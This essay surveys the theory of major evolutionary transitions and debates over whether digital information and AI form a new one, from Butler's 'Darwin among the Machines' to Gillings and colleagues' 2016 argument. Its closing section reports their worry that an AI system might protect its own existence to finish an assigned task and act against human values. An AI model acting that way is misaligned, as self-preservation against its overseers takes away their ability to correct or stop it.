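# Digital technology and AI as a possible next major transition in evolution

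## What a major evolutionary transition is

A major evolutionary transition is a change in how living things store and pass on hereditary information, or in what counts as a reproducing unit. The biologists John Maynard Smith and Eörs Szathmáry gave the idea its standard form in their 1995 book, *The Major Transitions in Evolution*. Their list begins with molecules that copied themselves and ends with human language. Some biologists and students of culture now ask whether digital technology and artificial intelligence (AI) belong on it too.

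In a 1997 conversation with Richard Dawkins for Web of Stories, an online archive of filmed recollections, Maynard Smith said that language was the last transition the book discussed but not the last that would happen, and he mentioned an electronic one that "we're now living through". The book did not develop the idea. In *Cultural Evolutionary Tipping Points in the Storage and Transmission of Information*, Bentley and O'Brien (2012) put the Internet at the recent end of a series that starts with language and includes cave art and writing, though they described these as tipping points in culture. The microbiologist Paul Rainey made a much stronger claim in *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI* (2023), arguing that people and AI devices could fuse into a new kind of evolving individual, and that this could begin soon. His *Autogenic transitions in individuality*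 (2026) set out three routes by which AI might redirect human evolution, two of which could end in such an individual.

### Replicators, populations and units of selection

A replicator is anything that gets copied and whose properties affect how many copies of it exist. Genes are the standard example. When an antibiotic is present, a bacterial gene that breaks it down ends up in more cells than a version that does not.

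Heredity is the tendency of offspring to resemble their parents in the ways that parents differ from one another. For example, dark mice have mostly dark pups, and pale mice have mostly pale ones. DNA accounts for most heredity in living things, but not all of it. Jablonka and Lamb (2006), in *The evolution of information in the major transitions*, point out that a cell's membranes form only in association with existing membranes of the same kind, so a daughter cell inherits a membrane as well as the genes for making one.

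A Darwinian population is a collection of things that vary, reproduce, resemble their parents and differ in reproductive success. The bacteria in a pond are an example. The pebbles on its shore differ in size and hardness, and some last longer than others, but they are not a Darwinian population because they don't reproduce.

The unit of selection is the level at which heritable differences in reproductive success occur, and selection can act at several levels at once. In Rainey's honeybee example, colonies differ from one another, they leave daughter colonies, and a daughter colony resembles its parent because its members descend from a single queen. The colony is therefore a unit of selection, as are the bees and the cells inside them. Cancer is a case of selection among cells. A cell with a mutation that keeps it dividing outbreeds its neighbours and harms the body.

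### The 1995 list

Selection can act among colonies only once colonies exist, and for most of the history of life there were none. Maynard Smith and Szathmáry wanted to explain how such new levels, and new means of inheritance, first arose. Their eight transitions are listed below in the order Jablonka and Lamb give.

| Before | After | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| Replicating molecules | Populations of molecules in compartments (protocells) | Molecules in one compartment began to succeed or fail together |
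| Independent genes | Chromosomes | Linked genes replicate at the same time and travel together |
| RNA as both gene and enzyme | DNA as gene, protein as enzyme | Storage of information and chemical work went to different molecules |
| Prokaryotes (simple cells, such as bacteria) | Eukaryotes (complex cells with a nucleus) | Once free-living cells became parts of another cell |
| Asexual clones | Sexual populations | Offspring began to draw genetic information from two parents |
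| Single-celled eukaryotes | Multicellular organisms with differentiated cells | Genetically identical cells took on different tasks |
| Solitary individuals | Colonies with non-reproductive castes | Some members work for the colony and leave the breeding to others |
| Primate societies | Human societies with language | Words began to carry information between generations alongside genes |

Three features recur in the list, and the most quoted is the loss of independent replication. Units that could reproduce alone before the transition can afterwards reproduce only as parts of something larger. For example, mitochondria, which supply complex cells with energy, descend from free-living bacteria but can no longer reproduce outside a cell.

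Maynard Smith and Szathmáry argued that natural selection can favour such a surrender because the smaller units can gain more by cooperating than by competing. Chromosomes are an example. If a protocell needs ten different genes and holds two free-floating copies of each, every copy ends up at random in one of the two daughter cells when it splits. A daughter cell has a 75 percent chance of getting at least one copy of any given gene, but only about a 6 percent chance (0.75 to the tenth power) of getting all ten. Biologists call the loss of fitness from splits that leave out a needed gene the assortment load. If the ten genes are linked in a single string, and the cell holds two copies of the string, the chance of getting all ten rises to 75 percent. Linkage also stops genes within the cell from competing to replicate faster, because the string replicates as a whole. *Toward major evolutionary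 transitions theory 2.0* (Szathmáry 2015) describes a model in which these two advantages are strong enough to spread chromosomes through a population of protocells, even though a long string replicates more slowly than a loose gene.

Division of labour is another recurring feature of major transitions. Most researchers think that early life went through a stage in which RNA both carried hereditary information and catalysed the cell's reactions. A larger alphabet of chemical letters would have made RNA a better catalyst but caused more copying errors. If fitness is the product of catalytic power and copying accuracy, it peaks at a modest alphabet size, and selection would not enlarge the alphabet further. Proteins do not have to replicate, so once they took over catalysis they could evolve a far wider range of functions, and the nucleic acids could specialise in being copied.

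The last recurring feature is a new way of transmitting information, such as the genetic code or language. Maynard Smith described humans as having a dual inheritance system, in which words and genes transmit information in parallel.

Not every transition has all three features, and Szathmáry insists that nobody ever claimed that they all do. The list is therefore hard to use as a strict test, since lacking one feature does not rule a candidate out. Critics have also complained that the transitions are not all the same kind of thing.

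### The 2015 revision

Twenty years after the book, Szathmáry cut the list to seven: protocells, the genetic code (together with the machinery that translates it into proteins), eukaryotic cells, plastids, multicellularity, animal societies with non-reproductive castes, and human societies with language. Much of the change came from the biologist Andrew Bourke's idea of dividing each transition into the formation of a group, its maintenance, and its later transformation. Some events once counted as separate transitions became phases of another. For example, the origin of chromosomes is now the last phase in the making of protocells.

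Szathmáry removed sex from the list for a different reason. Two mating animals share the benefits of reproduction, but the pair does not become a building block of anything larger, and it does not produce offspring that are themselves pairs. He now treats sex as part of how the complex cell arose and held together, but adds that a better account of that cell's origin might justify reversing the decision.

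Plastids, the bodies in plant and algal cells that capture light, came from a bacterium that a complex cell engulfed long after mitochondria were in place. Some lineages of complex cells seem never to have had plastids. On several occasions, complex cells have also engulfed and kept other complex cells that already had plastids.

Szathmáry also added a column for "limited" transitions, which have the usual features but have not led to a great branching of new forms. For example, the amoeba *Paulinella* took in a photosynthetic bacterium some 60 million years ago, apparently independently of the plants, but has so far produced few new forms. By Szathmáry's account, nobody can tell whether a transition happening now will prove major or limited, because that depends on how much its descendants later branch. He does think a transition can be recognized while it is under way. If units that used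 to reproduce independently join up, exploit the advantages of acting together, and show some novelty in inheritance, the population is "definitely on its way". By that rule, a new storage medium would not be enough on its own.

A transition also need not displace what came before it. Koonin (2016), in *Viruses and mobile elements as drivers of evolutionary transitions*, stresses that simpler and more complex levels coexist, as the survival of bacteria shows.

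### Information or individuality

The definition at the head of this section contains an "or", and a good deal hangs on it.

On the informational reading, a transition is a change in how hereditary information is stored and transmitted. Maynard Smith explained the idea this way in Web of Stories' *Major transitions in evolution*, giving sex as an example because offspring get their information from two parents instead of one. *Transitions in cognitive evolution* (2023) supports this reading by arguing that a change in the basis of inheritance alters what can evolve afterwards. For example, organisms with chromosomes could build up networks of genes that loose replicators could not.

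On the individuality reading, an event counts as a major transition only if units that once reproduced separately became parts of a larger unit that reproduces as a whole. Biologists call these events transitions in individuality. *Conflict and conflict resolution in the major transitions* (2023) defines an individual as a stable, physically discrete thing whose interdependent parts act together towards common reproductive goals, with little conflict among them.

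This second standard removes several entries from the 1995 list. Jablonka and Lamb noted that neither the move from RNA to DNA and proteins nor the arrival of language assembled lower-level units into a higher one. Both reorganised an existing individual so that it could use and transmit a new type of information. Sex produced sexual populations and species, which are not cohesive wholes that reproduce as units. *The Evolution of Complex Multicellularity in Land Plants* (2024) lists four uncontroversial cases: the protocell, the complex cell, multicellularity, and animal societies with sterile castes. According to *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* (2025), the field has shifted towards this narrower view in search of theoretical unity.

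Szathmáry has not accepted this. The biologist David Queller observed that the 1995 book was really two books, one about inheritance and one about cooperation, and Szathmáry answered that the dual approach was "a feature rather than a bug". The slides for his 2019 lecture *Major transitions 2.0 and human origins and evolution* still carry the heading "Two books in one". He grants that human society is not a new individual in the way an animal's body or a termite mound is, because human groups are too short-lived in a purely biological sense. But he thinks language still belongs on the list of major transitions, because people cooperate on a large scale with non-relatives, negotiate who does what, and have a powerful new inheritance system.

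The claims about digital technology divide in the same way. The claim that data in computers form a new inheritance system requires only the informational reading, with language as the precedent. Rainey's claim is much more demanding because it requires composites of humans and AI that vary, reproduce and inherit as composites. Evidence for the first claim does little to support the second, because the Internet could change how every human society passes on knowledge without producing a new organism.

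### Fraternal and egalitarian transitions

Queller also sorted transitions in individuality by who joins whom. Fraternal transitions unite relatives. Egalitarian transitions unite unlike partners.

Multicellularity is the model example of a fraternal transition. In an animal, one fertilised egg divides and its descendants stay together, so the body's cells carry virtually the same genes. The first benefit was probably size, which helped with feeding or dispersal, and specialisation came later. A skin cell leaves no descendants outside the body, but its genes reach the next generation through the eggs or sperm. Kinship therefore does much to limit conflict between cells. Multicellularity arose more than 20 times, according to Szathmáry, though the spectacular forms appeared only among plants, animals and fungi. Termite colonies, whose workers are relatives, are another example of a fraternal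 transition.

The complex cell is the model of an egalitarian transition. It most likely arose from at least two microbes, a bacterium and the host it came to live in, which was an archaeon (a simple cell from a group distinct from the bacteria). The bacterium's descendants became mitochondria. The partnership gave the cell more energy per gene, which let it run a much larger set of genes. DNA from the bacterium probably invaded the host's compact genome and broke it up. The nucleus then separated the reading of genes from the building of proteins, which made more elaborate control of genes possible. Biologists still disagree about the order of events, particularly about whether the host could engulf other cells before it acquired mitochondria. Szathmáry considers the evidence from family trees inconclusive, but he rejects the argument that engulfing took too much energy to evolve without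 mitochondria.

Partners of different kinds cannot divide up reproduction as the cells of a body do. In a lichen, a partnership of fungus and alga, the fungus cannot reproduce for the alga, because fungal cells never give rise to algal ones. Both must keep reproducing, and the partnership is stable only if they do so roughly in step and on fair terms. A union of humans and AI would be this sort of partnership. Rainey thinks humans are unlikely to leave reproduction to a few members, as bees in a hive do, and rests his whole case on the egalitarian route.

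### Limited and unlimited heredity

Some inheritance systems can carry only a few different messages, while others can carry a vast number. The Hungarian chemist Tibor Gánti designed a theoretical protocell, the chemoton, that contains a chain molecule. In the simplest version, the chain consists of one repeated unit, so the main thing a parent can pass on through it is its length. If chains have at most 100 units, there are 100 possible messages. If the chain has two kinds of unit, their order also matters, and a chain of 100 units has 2 to the power of 100 possible sequences, or about 10 to the power of 30. With the four letters of DNA, a chain of that length has about 10 to the power of 60.

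Heredity is limited when there are few possible types, typically far fewer than the individuals that carry them, and unlimited when the possible types vastly outnumber all the individuals that have ever lived. With unlimited heredity, no population can exhaust the possible types, so evolution can keep producing new ones. Szathmáry sees the same progress from limited to unlimited heredity in three domains: genetics, epigenetics and language. Epigenetic heredity passes on states of gene activity, which is how a liver cell's descendants remain liver cells, and powerful systems of this kind made complex bodies possible. Language began with a handful of words and grew into a system with complex syntax. He concludes that for humans, "It is culture where the main action is going on," because language let culture accumulate without any fixed limit, while medicine and farming weakened natural selection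 on human biology.

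## Early ideas of machines as a stage of evolution, from Butler to the noosphere

People began to compare machines with evolving species almost as soon as Charles Darwin published *On the Origin of Species* in 1859. In an 1860 review of the book, the American botanist Asa Gray used boats to illustrate natural selection. Builders try out new rigs and rudders, keep the best for each purpose and let the rest wear out, so that one primitive boat gives rise to scows, skiffs and sloops. *Babbage Meets Darwin*, a history of the idea of evolving machines, describes this as perhaps the first such comparison in print. Gray had to suppose that boats could reproduce ("If boats could engender"), and much of the early argument about machine evolution was an attempt to get around the fact that machines do not.

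### Samuel Butler and the clover

Samuel Butler was an English sheep farmer in New Zealand when he read Darwin. In June 1863 he sent a Christchurch newspaper a letter titled "Darwin among the Machines", later collected in *Canterbury Pieces*. In it he described machines as a new kingdom of life descended from the lever. He thought a naturalist could sort them into species and would find useless leftover parts that revealed their ancestry. The bulky clocks of the thirteenth century had given rise to the pocket watch, and he thought watches might one day drive clocks to extinction.

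Butler replaced natural selection with selection by people, who improve the machines that serve them and abandon the others, much as farmers breed cattle. Later writers on AI call this a breeder scenario and contrast it with an ecosystem scenario, in which whatever spreads best becomes common whether or not anyone wants it. The economist Alfred Marshall imagined an ecosystem scenario in about 1867, in a paper for a Cambridge discussion club. His machine could learn and build others like itself with small accidental differences. The copies best suited to their surroundings would get fuel most easily and run longest, so nobody would have to choose among them. Hardly anyone knew of the paper, which remained unpublished until 1994.

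Butler returned to the subject in his novel *Erewhon* (1872), whose narrator translates a treatise against machines. In the chapter *The Machines*, the treatise answers the objection that machines have no reproductive system. It argues that red clover cannot reproduce without the bumblebee, yet nobody concludes that clover has no reproductive system. The bee is part of that system, just as the people who build steam engines are part of the engines' reproductive system.

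A critic could still object that no steam engine ever made another steam engine. Butler answered that a complicated machine is less like an animal than like "a city or society". Each part has its own specialised breeders, as a lathe might breed pistons, and assembling the parts is a further stage of reproduction. Ant colonies likewise reproduce although most ants never breed.

The clover comparison is weaker than it looks, because the bee only moves pollen and the instructions for making clover are in the clover's own cells. The instructions for making a steam engine in 1872 were in drawings, casting patterns and engineers' heads, not in the engine. An engineer could copy an engine by taking it apart and measuring it, but would then be supplying the instructions as well as the labour. A virus would have been a better example for Butler, because it carries its own instructions and relies on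 a cell to copy them. Still, Butler had seen that a thing can evolve even if something else reproduces it. The idea that AI systems could evolve as a population while humans still build them depends on the same point.

### Dependence as control

In the 1863 letter Butler expected machines to succeed humanity and to keep people as people keep horses and dogs. He thought people would live comfortably enough, because machines would need them to supply fuel, make repairs and build new machines. He called for the destruction of every machine, and added that if this was impossible, people were already slaves.

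*Erewhon* contains a fuller argument, in a treatise by a fictional writer. He considers the objection that humans will always be the masters because a machine that stops being useful goes out of existence. He replies that humans depend on machines for their existence too. If they lost every tool, all their clothing and all knowledge of how to make more, they would die out in six weeks, apart from a few miserable survivors.

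People's dependence on machines does not show that machines control them. Butler himself says that machines depend on people too, and people would also starve without wheat, which does not control them. His argument from competition is better. Machines cannot struggle against one another as animals do, so people do it for them by scrapping poor machines and building better ones. Anyone who stops falls behind those who carry on. Machines could therefore keep improving even if many of the people involved would prefer to stop, and without any machine wanting anything. Worries about an AI race follow much the same reasoning.

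In Butler's *Erewhon*, a character writes a treatise arguing that the speed at which machines are developing is more worrying than any existing machine. He compares the last thousand years of machinery with perhaps twenty million years of conscious life, and proposes destroying the most advanced machines while they are still harmless. It is hard to know how much of this Butler believed, since the argument is a fictional character's and commentators disagree about whether Butler meant to support Darwin or criticise him.

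The narrator of George Eliot's *Impressions of Theophrastus Such* (1879) foresees machines that no longer depend on people at all. They supply, repair and reproduce themselves, and they do everything people do without being conscious of it. Humans then fade out. Butler thought Eliot had "cribbed" the idea from him. She offered no evolutionary mechanism for this replacement, but Hans Moravec and Susan Blackmore later did.

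### Machines as limbs

Butler also argued the opposite case. In an 1865 article, "Lucubratio Ebria", he wrote that "a previous correspondent", in fact Butler himself, had been wrong to treat machines as creatures in their own right. He now described machines as limbs that people wear outside their bodies. In his view, a pocket-book holds part of its owner's memory, and a railway train is a foot that five hundred people can own at once. In his preface to *Erewhon*, Butler traced the theory in his later book *Life and Habit* to this second view.

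The article also contains an early version of the idea that people inherit culture alongside their genes. Butler wrote that people are children of the plough, the ship and the printing press as well as of their parents, because the tools and institutions they are born into determine what limbs they will have. This fits the informational reading of a major transition fairly well. It gives much weaker support to the claim that humans and machines could become one individual, because people with tools do not have children born with tools, and a train owned by five hundred people is not part of them in the way a foot is part of a body.

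In 1929 the physicist J. D. Bernal argued in *The World, the Flesh & the Devil* that the decisive step in extending the human body would come when surgeons joined machinery to living tissue. People had been adding things to their bodies since an ape first picked up a stone, but nearly all of these additions, including clothes and spectacles, had stayed outside the skin. Bernal reckoned that a civilised worker's limbs used nine-tenths of the energy in food and contributed little to thinking. His "mechanical man" would live for 60 to 120 years in an ordinary body, after which surgeons would transfer the brain to a short cylinder with an artificial heart and lungs, and connect its nerves to instruments and tools.

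Bernal considered the objection that an unaltered person could simply operate very responsive machines. He conceded that the first transformed people might perform worse than healthy people, though better than dead ones. But he thought human physiology would eventually become the limit.

He then went further than Butler, arguing that if surgeons could connect a nerve to an electrical device, they could also connect it to another brain. Groups of brains would become permanent compound minds. New members would replace those who died, without any break in the common memory, and some members would specialise in sensing or in maintaining the others. This is close to the modern idea of a transition in individuality, in which the parts divide labour and lose their independence.

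In Bernal's scheme, people reproduce only in the first, fleshly stage of life, so every generation would start as ordinary humans and need the surgery again. A compound mind would last by replacing its members and would leave no daughter minds, so selection could not act on a population of them. This would not have troubled Bernal, who described the scheme as a departure from evolution's methods. He gave it "about an even chance" of happening. He also expected people to keep artificial life as a servant and to let it evolve freely only in experiments.

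### The noosphere

While Butler and Bernal wrote about machines and bodies, the Soviet geochemist Vladimir Vernadsky asked how living things change the chemistry of the planet's surface. In *The Biosphere and the Noosphere*, Vernadsky (1945) used "living matter" for the sum of all organisms, avoiding the word "life" because he thought it led into philosophy and religion. He estimated that living matter makes up about 0.25 percent of the weight of the biosphere, the region of the Earth where organisms live. Yet organisms keep atoms moving in and out of that region, and rocks they produced make up a large part of it.

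Vernadsky adopted the geologist James Dana's observation that central nervous systems have grown, irregularly, over geological time, from crustaceans and molluscs to humans. He argued that brains had increased the geological effect of living matter, and that human thought and labour had now become a geological force. He called the resulting state of the biosphere the noosphere, from the Greek for "mind", and wrote to a colleague, "We live in a transition to the noösphere." He regarded even the two world wars as part of a geological process.

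Pierre Teilhard de Chardin, a French Jesuit and palaeontologist, used the word "noosphere" differently from Vernadsky. He knew of the lectures Vernadsky gave in Paris in 1922–23, according to the English edition of Vernadsky's *The Biosphere*. But in *The Formation of the Noosphere* Teilhard described an "envelope of thinking substance" around the planet, outside and above the biosphere. He called it a biological entity and set out to describe its anatomy and physiology. He also believed it was converging on a final unity, the Omega Point, which he identified with Christ.

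Geochemists can test much of what Vernadsky claimed by measuring how much material people move or by looking for substances that did not exist before humans. Teilhard's claim to be describing a single organism is harder to test, and no measurement could show how far away the Omega Point is. But Times Higher Education's *An early fan of Mother Earth from Mother Russia* notes that Vernadsky, an atheist, adhered to a Russian school of thought called cosmism, and it describes his noosphere as something humanity is destined to bring about, although nothing in the geochemistry supports such a destiny.

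Researchers who now study technology as a planetary system have inherited Vernadsky's approach, while Teilhard anticipated the idea of humanity as a single global organism. Neither man described a Darwinian population, since there is only one noosphere, it has no parent or offspring, and the people in it still reproduce separately.

### Machines that carry their own description

The mathematician John von Neumann supplied what Butler's steam engines lacked. In the late 1940s he asked what a machine would need in order to build a copy of itself, and his answer had four parts:

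- a universal constructor, which can build any machine if it has a description of that machine;
- a copier, which duplicates descriptions without acting on them;
- a controller, which runs the constructor and the copier and then attaches the new description to the new machine;
- a description of the constructor, the copier and the controller.

When the whole assembly runs, it produces another constructor, copier and controller with a description attached, and the offspring can do the same. The assembly uses the description twice, once as instructions and once as a string to copy. Otherwise the description would have to contain a description of itself, which would have to contain another, without end. Cells use DNA in the same two ways, though von Neumann worked out the logic before James Watson and Francis Crick published the structure of DNA in 1953.

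The scheme also allows for evolution. If the description includes an additional device, a copying error in that part gives the offspring an altered device, which its own offspring inherit. An error in the part that describes the constructor will usually leave the offspring sterile. Because descriptions can be any length, these machines have unlimited heredity.

Von Neumann worked out his design for a self-reproducing machine in a cellular automaton, a grid of cells that change state by fixed rules. Arthur Burks published it in 1966, after von Neumann's death. Von Neumann had shown that machines could in principle reproduce and inherit changes, but he designed his replicator by hand, and no population of replicators competed for anything. In *Evolving Symbiosis, from Barricelli's Legacy to Collective Intelligence*, Ashford, Cvjetko and colleagues (2026) contrast his approach with that of Nils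 Aall Barricelli, who wanted replicators to appear without a designer.

Starting in 1953, Barricelli ran his experiments on the computer at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton. His world was a row of 512 cells, each empty or holding a number. In each generation, a number moved as many cells as its value, to the right if positive and to the left if negative, so a 5 in cell 100 went to cell 105. If cell 105 had held a −3 in the previous generation, the 5 also left a copy three cells to the left of where it started, in cell 97. A number could therefore multiply only by meeting other numbers. Mutations came from a separate rule for when two numbers landed in the same cell, which replaced them with a new number or deleted both.

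These rules produced groups of numbers that reproduced together, which Barricelli called symbioorganisms. Some exchanged segments, much as chromosomes do in sex, and some repaired themselves after damage. Others were parasites that could reproduce only near a host. Grouping also allowed more heritable variation. If each number has only two variants, a group of ten can take 1,024 forms. In a later experiment, organisms competing for the same place played a game called TacTix, using strategies encoded in their numbers, and the winner reproduced. Their play improved over the generations. Ashford and colleagues repeated the basic experiments and also saw cooperating groups form and persist as replicating units.

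Barricelli's organisms partly resemble an egalitarian transition, since different numbers joined and reproduced as a group. But the numbers could not multiply separately beforehand, so the experiments are a better model of how replication starts than of how existing replicators merge. They are also the earliest known case of a population evolving inside a computer, which some people now expect of AI. When every cell followed the same rules, organisms formed, but new kinds soon stopped appearing. Change continued for longer when different stretches of the row followed different rules.

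## The claim that digital information is the next transition

Barricelli's numbers reproduced according to rules he wrote. Most digital data, such as photographs and spreadsheets, follows no such rules and is copied only when a person or a program copies it. In *Information in the Biosphere* (2016), the biologists Michael Gillings and Darrell Kemp and the communication researcher Martin Hilbert argued that this data nevertheless behaves much like genes, and that its spread is part of an evolutionary transition comparable to the origin of DNA or language. They were developing an idea that Maynard Smith and Szathmáry had raised in the 1990s but not pursued.

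### Remarks from the 1990s

In a 1997 conversation with Dawkins (Web of Stories, *Examples of major transitions in evolution*), Maynard Smith described information as passing electronically "between people and between generations". Dawkins then observed that in almost all the transitions except language, selfish entities at one level combine into a new entity at the next level up, and Maynard Smith agreed. He was not asked where electronics belonged, but he described only the movement of information, which groups electronics with language. In *The origins of life*, a shorter version of their book for general readers, Maynard Smith and Szathmáry (1999) suggested that electronic storage and transmission might be another major transition, now under way.

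These remarks include no argument, but the words "between generations" set a condition. A telephone call carries information electronically, yet usually leaves nothing for the next generation to inherit.

### What counts as a change in information

Jablonka and Lamb offer a more exact test. They count something as information if a receiver, which can be a living thing or something designed by living things, can react to its form in a way that serves a function. For heredity, the receiver must also rebuild the sender's state, perhaps slightly modified, and variations in the sender must produce similar variations in the receiver. A computer can be a receiver because people designed it. When it copies a file from another computer, it rebuilds the same arrangement of bits, including any changes somebody has made, so digital copying meets the test for heredity, at least in a minimal sense.

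Jablonka and Lamb's treatment of DNA also gives the digital claim a precedent. Maynard Smith and Szathmáry had counted the move from RNA to DNA and proteins as one transition. Jablonka and Lamb counted the change of storage molecule and the origin of the genetic code as two. They placed the change of molecule first, although biologists more often assume the reverse order. DNA probably took over storage because it is more stable than RNA. Its copying machinery probably evolved through fairly simple changes to the machinery that already copied RNA, and no new higher-level unit formed. If a change of storage medium can be a major transition by itself, then moving the world's records from paper and film to magnetic disks is at least a candidate.

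Jablonka and Lamb also added the nervous system to the list of major transitions. Maynard Smith and Szathmáry had left it out because they did not feel competent to deal with it, as Shalizi noted in *Major Transitions Minor*, his 1999 review of their popular book. Jablonka and Lamb had at first overlooked it because they were focused on information passed between individuals, and nerves carry information among the cells of one animal. They included it because it produced a new type of individual and let animals learn from one another, which led to a new kind of inheritance. Computers might qualify for similar reasons, but much of that case would rest on consequences that nobody can see yet.

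Jablonka and Lamb's table ends with language, but *Disentangling the schema turn* (2025), a paper on database design, credits them with recognising writing, printing and digital computing as further major changes in how people store and transmit information. Partridge, Mitchell and colleagues (2025), in *Broadening Ontologization Design*, likewise treat digitalization as the latest step in a series that runs from brains through speech, writing and printing. Such a series makes the digital step look natural but also less special, so anyone who counts computing as a major transition needs a reason for ranking it above the printing press.

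### The 2016 argument and its table

Gillings and colleagues start from the premise that past transitions changed how replicators store and pass on information, and that each new replicator depended on the activity of earlier ones. They argue that digital information, like biological information, can be stored, copied, expressed, selected and recombined. They add that the two are merging, as separate units merged in some earlier transitions, and conclude that this merger could transform life on a scale similar to that of past transitions.

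The table below gives the main entries from their comparison of four kinds of information. They describe the values as indicative only.

| | RNA | DNA | Culture | Digital code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Period | Before 3.8 billion years ago | 3.8 billion years ago to now | 100,000 years ago to now | Now and in future |
| Unit | RNA nucleotide | DNA nucleotide | Speech sound or written character | Bit |
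| Copying errors | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in a million | 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 billion | Many in speech, fewer by scribes, fewest in print | 1 in a million to 1 in 10¹⁷ |
| Maximum size | 1,700 to 30,000 letters (RNA viruses) | 1 million to 100 billion letters | A sentence to an encyclopedia of 100 million words | Far above 8 × 10²⁴ bits (one yottabyte) |
| Expressed as | RNA enzymes, protocells | Bodies | Human minds, singly and together | Natural and artificial intelligence |

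The RNA and DNA columns show why accuracy matters. Each time a human cell divides, it copies about 6.2 billion letters of DNA. At one error in 10 billion letters, it makes fewer than one mistake on average, compared with about 6,200 at RNA's best rate.

The digital error rates in the table cover an enormous range. A one-gigabyte film contains 8 billion bits. At the lowest rate, about one copy in 12 million would contain a mistake, and at the highest, every copy would contain about 8,000 mistakes.

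The size row is harder to accept. The first three entries describe single messages (one virus's genome, one cell's genome, one encyclopedia), while the digital entry is the capacity of a planned storage facility. A fair comparison with the encyclopedia would use the largest single file or program, which is far smaller than the facility's capacity.

The table also puts speech, handwriting and print in one column. Gillings and colleagues compare the invention of alphabets, writing and printing with the move from RNA to DNA, because both made copying more accurate. By that comparison, the human equivalent of the move to DNA happened long before computers. Better accuracy alone therefore cannot justify a separate column for digital code, and the case for one depends on its other properties.

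### The five properties

The claim about storage is the easiest to accept. A disk or memory stick preserves its contents with less energy than a living cell uses to maintain its DNA. Gillings and colleagues also estimated that digital data, then about 5 × 10²¹ bytes, would rival the information in all the DNA on Earth in about 110 years.

The argument that digital information can be copied accurately relies on a theorem that Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, published in 1948. Any channel has some noise, but a sender can add extra bits that let the receiver detect and correct errors. As long as the sender transmits below the channel's capacity, the error rate can be made as small as desired. A second piece of evidence, a figure of 15 to 17 significant digits for an ordinary laptop, is weaker. It describes the precision of the laptop's arithmetic and has no direct bearing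 on how often the machine miscopies a bit.

The most interesting example of copying in support of this claim comes from biology. Researchers have chemically synthesised a bacterium's genome and used it to control a living cell. In principle, a laboratory could store an organism's DNA sequence on a computer for many years and then rebuild the organism from it. The file would then be part of a line of biological descent, and so much more closely connected to heredity than a film or an email is.

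Expression means that something acts on the code, as a cell acts on a gene. As examples, Gillings and colleagues cite algorithms that choose what people see online, set prices, assign work to Hong Kong's subway engineers and deliver automated psychological therapy. In biology, expression matters to evolution because a gene's effects change its chances of being copied. A pricing program's effects change its chances of being copied only if firms that profit from it install more copies, and Gillings and colleagues do not examine this step.

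Gillings and colleagues take their examples of selection from the Internet of the mid-2010s. People sent 500 million tweets a day, and some multiplied through retweets while many remained single copies. Each download of a video or email file also added a copy. Gillings and colleagues call the process more Lamarckian than Darwinian, meaning that changes made on purpose or acquired in use pass directly to the next copy. Wikipedia, for example, had received more than 750 million edits, most of them deliberate.

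Retweeting and Wikipedia editing don't quite show evolution by selection. Retweeting copies some messages more than others without changing them. Wikipedia's editors do make changes, but mostly to one shared page, so there is no population of rival pages. Joke images that people re-caption and pass on come closer, since some altered versions spread further than others.

The last property is recombination. Genetic recombination shuffles pieces of DNA from two parents, while a program can in principle combine any digital data with any other. Gillings and colleagues mention software that composes in the style of Mozart, and they treat data mining and meta-analysis (pooling results from many studies) as directed forms of recombination. This stretches the term, because although a meta-analysis contains numbers from earlier papers, a researcher chose them and drew a new conclusion, and the result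 need not resemble its sources in any heritable way.

### What the replicator is

Digital information could evolve even though people do the selecting, just as wheat does when farmers choose which seed to sow. The harder problem is to identify what is evolving in the digital case.

The replicator in digital information is hard to identify. Suppose somebody posts a video of a cat falling off a piano, and millions of people watch it. The replicator could be the file, a particular string of bits. But when a website converts the video to a smaller format, most of the bits change, and viewers still regard it as the same video. The replicator could instead be the sequence of pictures and sounds. But if other people start filming their own cats on pianos, what has spread is a joke, and jokes spread from person to person long before there were computers. If the joke is the replicator, the Internet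 only copies an old kind of replicator faster, and the table needs no digital column separate from the one for culture.

Counting copies does not settle the matter. In *Digital progress is starting to look like evolution in nature*, an article in the online magazine *The Conversation*, the three researchers wrote that digital information increases in number "with every download or view". But a phone that streams a video normally discards the data afterwards, and the next viewer gets a copy from the website's server, so most views leave no descendants. Backups do leave copies, but a replicator's own nature has to affect how many copies of it exist. A company that backs up its computers every night copies dull files as faithfully as popular ones, so the number of backup copies reflects the company's habits rather than anything about the files.

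It is also unclear whose success the number of copies measures. The person who filmed the cat may want fame, the website wants advertising revenue, and the viewers want to be amused. If advertisers complain, the website can delete the video even if it is spreading well. In *A Universe of Self-Replicating Code*, the historian of science George Dyson objects that people see digital code only in terms of what it can do for them and miss a real "universe of self-reproducing digital code".

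Dyson has a point, because biologists similarly ask which version of a gene leaves more copies, whether or not it helps the body that carries it. The question is most revealing when something spreads without helping its carrier, as with stretches of DNA that copy themselves around a genome and harm the cell. Most digital data does not spread this way. Office software spreads because offices want it, so studying its success in copying adds little to what its usefulness already explains. Videos that people cannot stop watching and later regret may be a partial exception.

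Computer viruses are a clearer example of a digital replicator. Gillings and colleagues describe them as competing with antivirus software across billions of machines, mostly without human involvement. A virus carries instructions for copying itself, its copies can infect other machines, and it spreads against the owners' wishes. It is therefore a replicator in the full sense, although programmers still write most of the new varieties. Whether AI systems have heritable variation of their own is a separate question, which the cat video example does not answer.

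### Two endings

Gillings and colleagues expect the relationship between biological and digital information to reach a critical point, though they do not say how anyone would recognise it. The two kinds of information might then compete through natural selection, or they might form a superorganism that divides up informational work with little conflict.

Gillings and his coauthors make little use of natural selection when they explain the danger. They worry that an AI system could make very effective decisions that are not aligned with human values. Such a system might protect its own existence because that helps it finish an assigned task, without any self-awareness. This danger comes from the system's ability to plan, and it would exist even if the system never copied itself. Gillings gave a more biological version in a Macquarie University press release, where he described the fusion of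 people and digital technology as a symbiosis and warned that any symbiosis can turn parasitic.

Sherwin (2024), in *Pan-Evo*, is less worried. He describes biological and non-biological information in terms of the same basic operations of innovation, transmission, adaptation and movement. He suggests that AI might do little harm to living things if humans and AI both behave intelligently, because AI and living things are best suited to very different environments. But their needs overlap, since both people and AI use electricity. Gillings and colleagues report that data centres' share of the world's electricity had grown from 1 to almost 3 percent in a decade.

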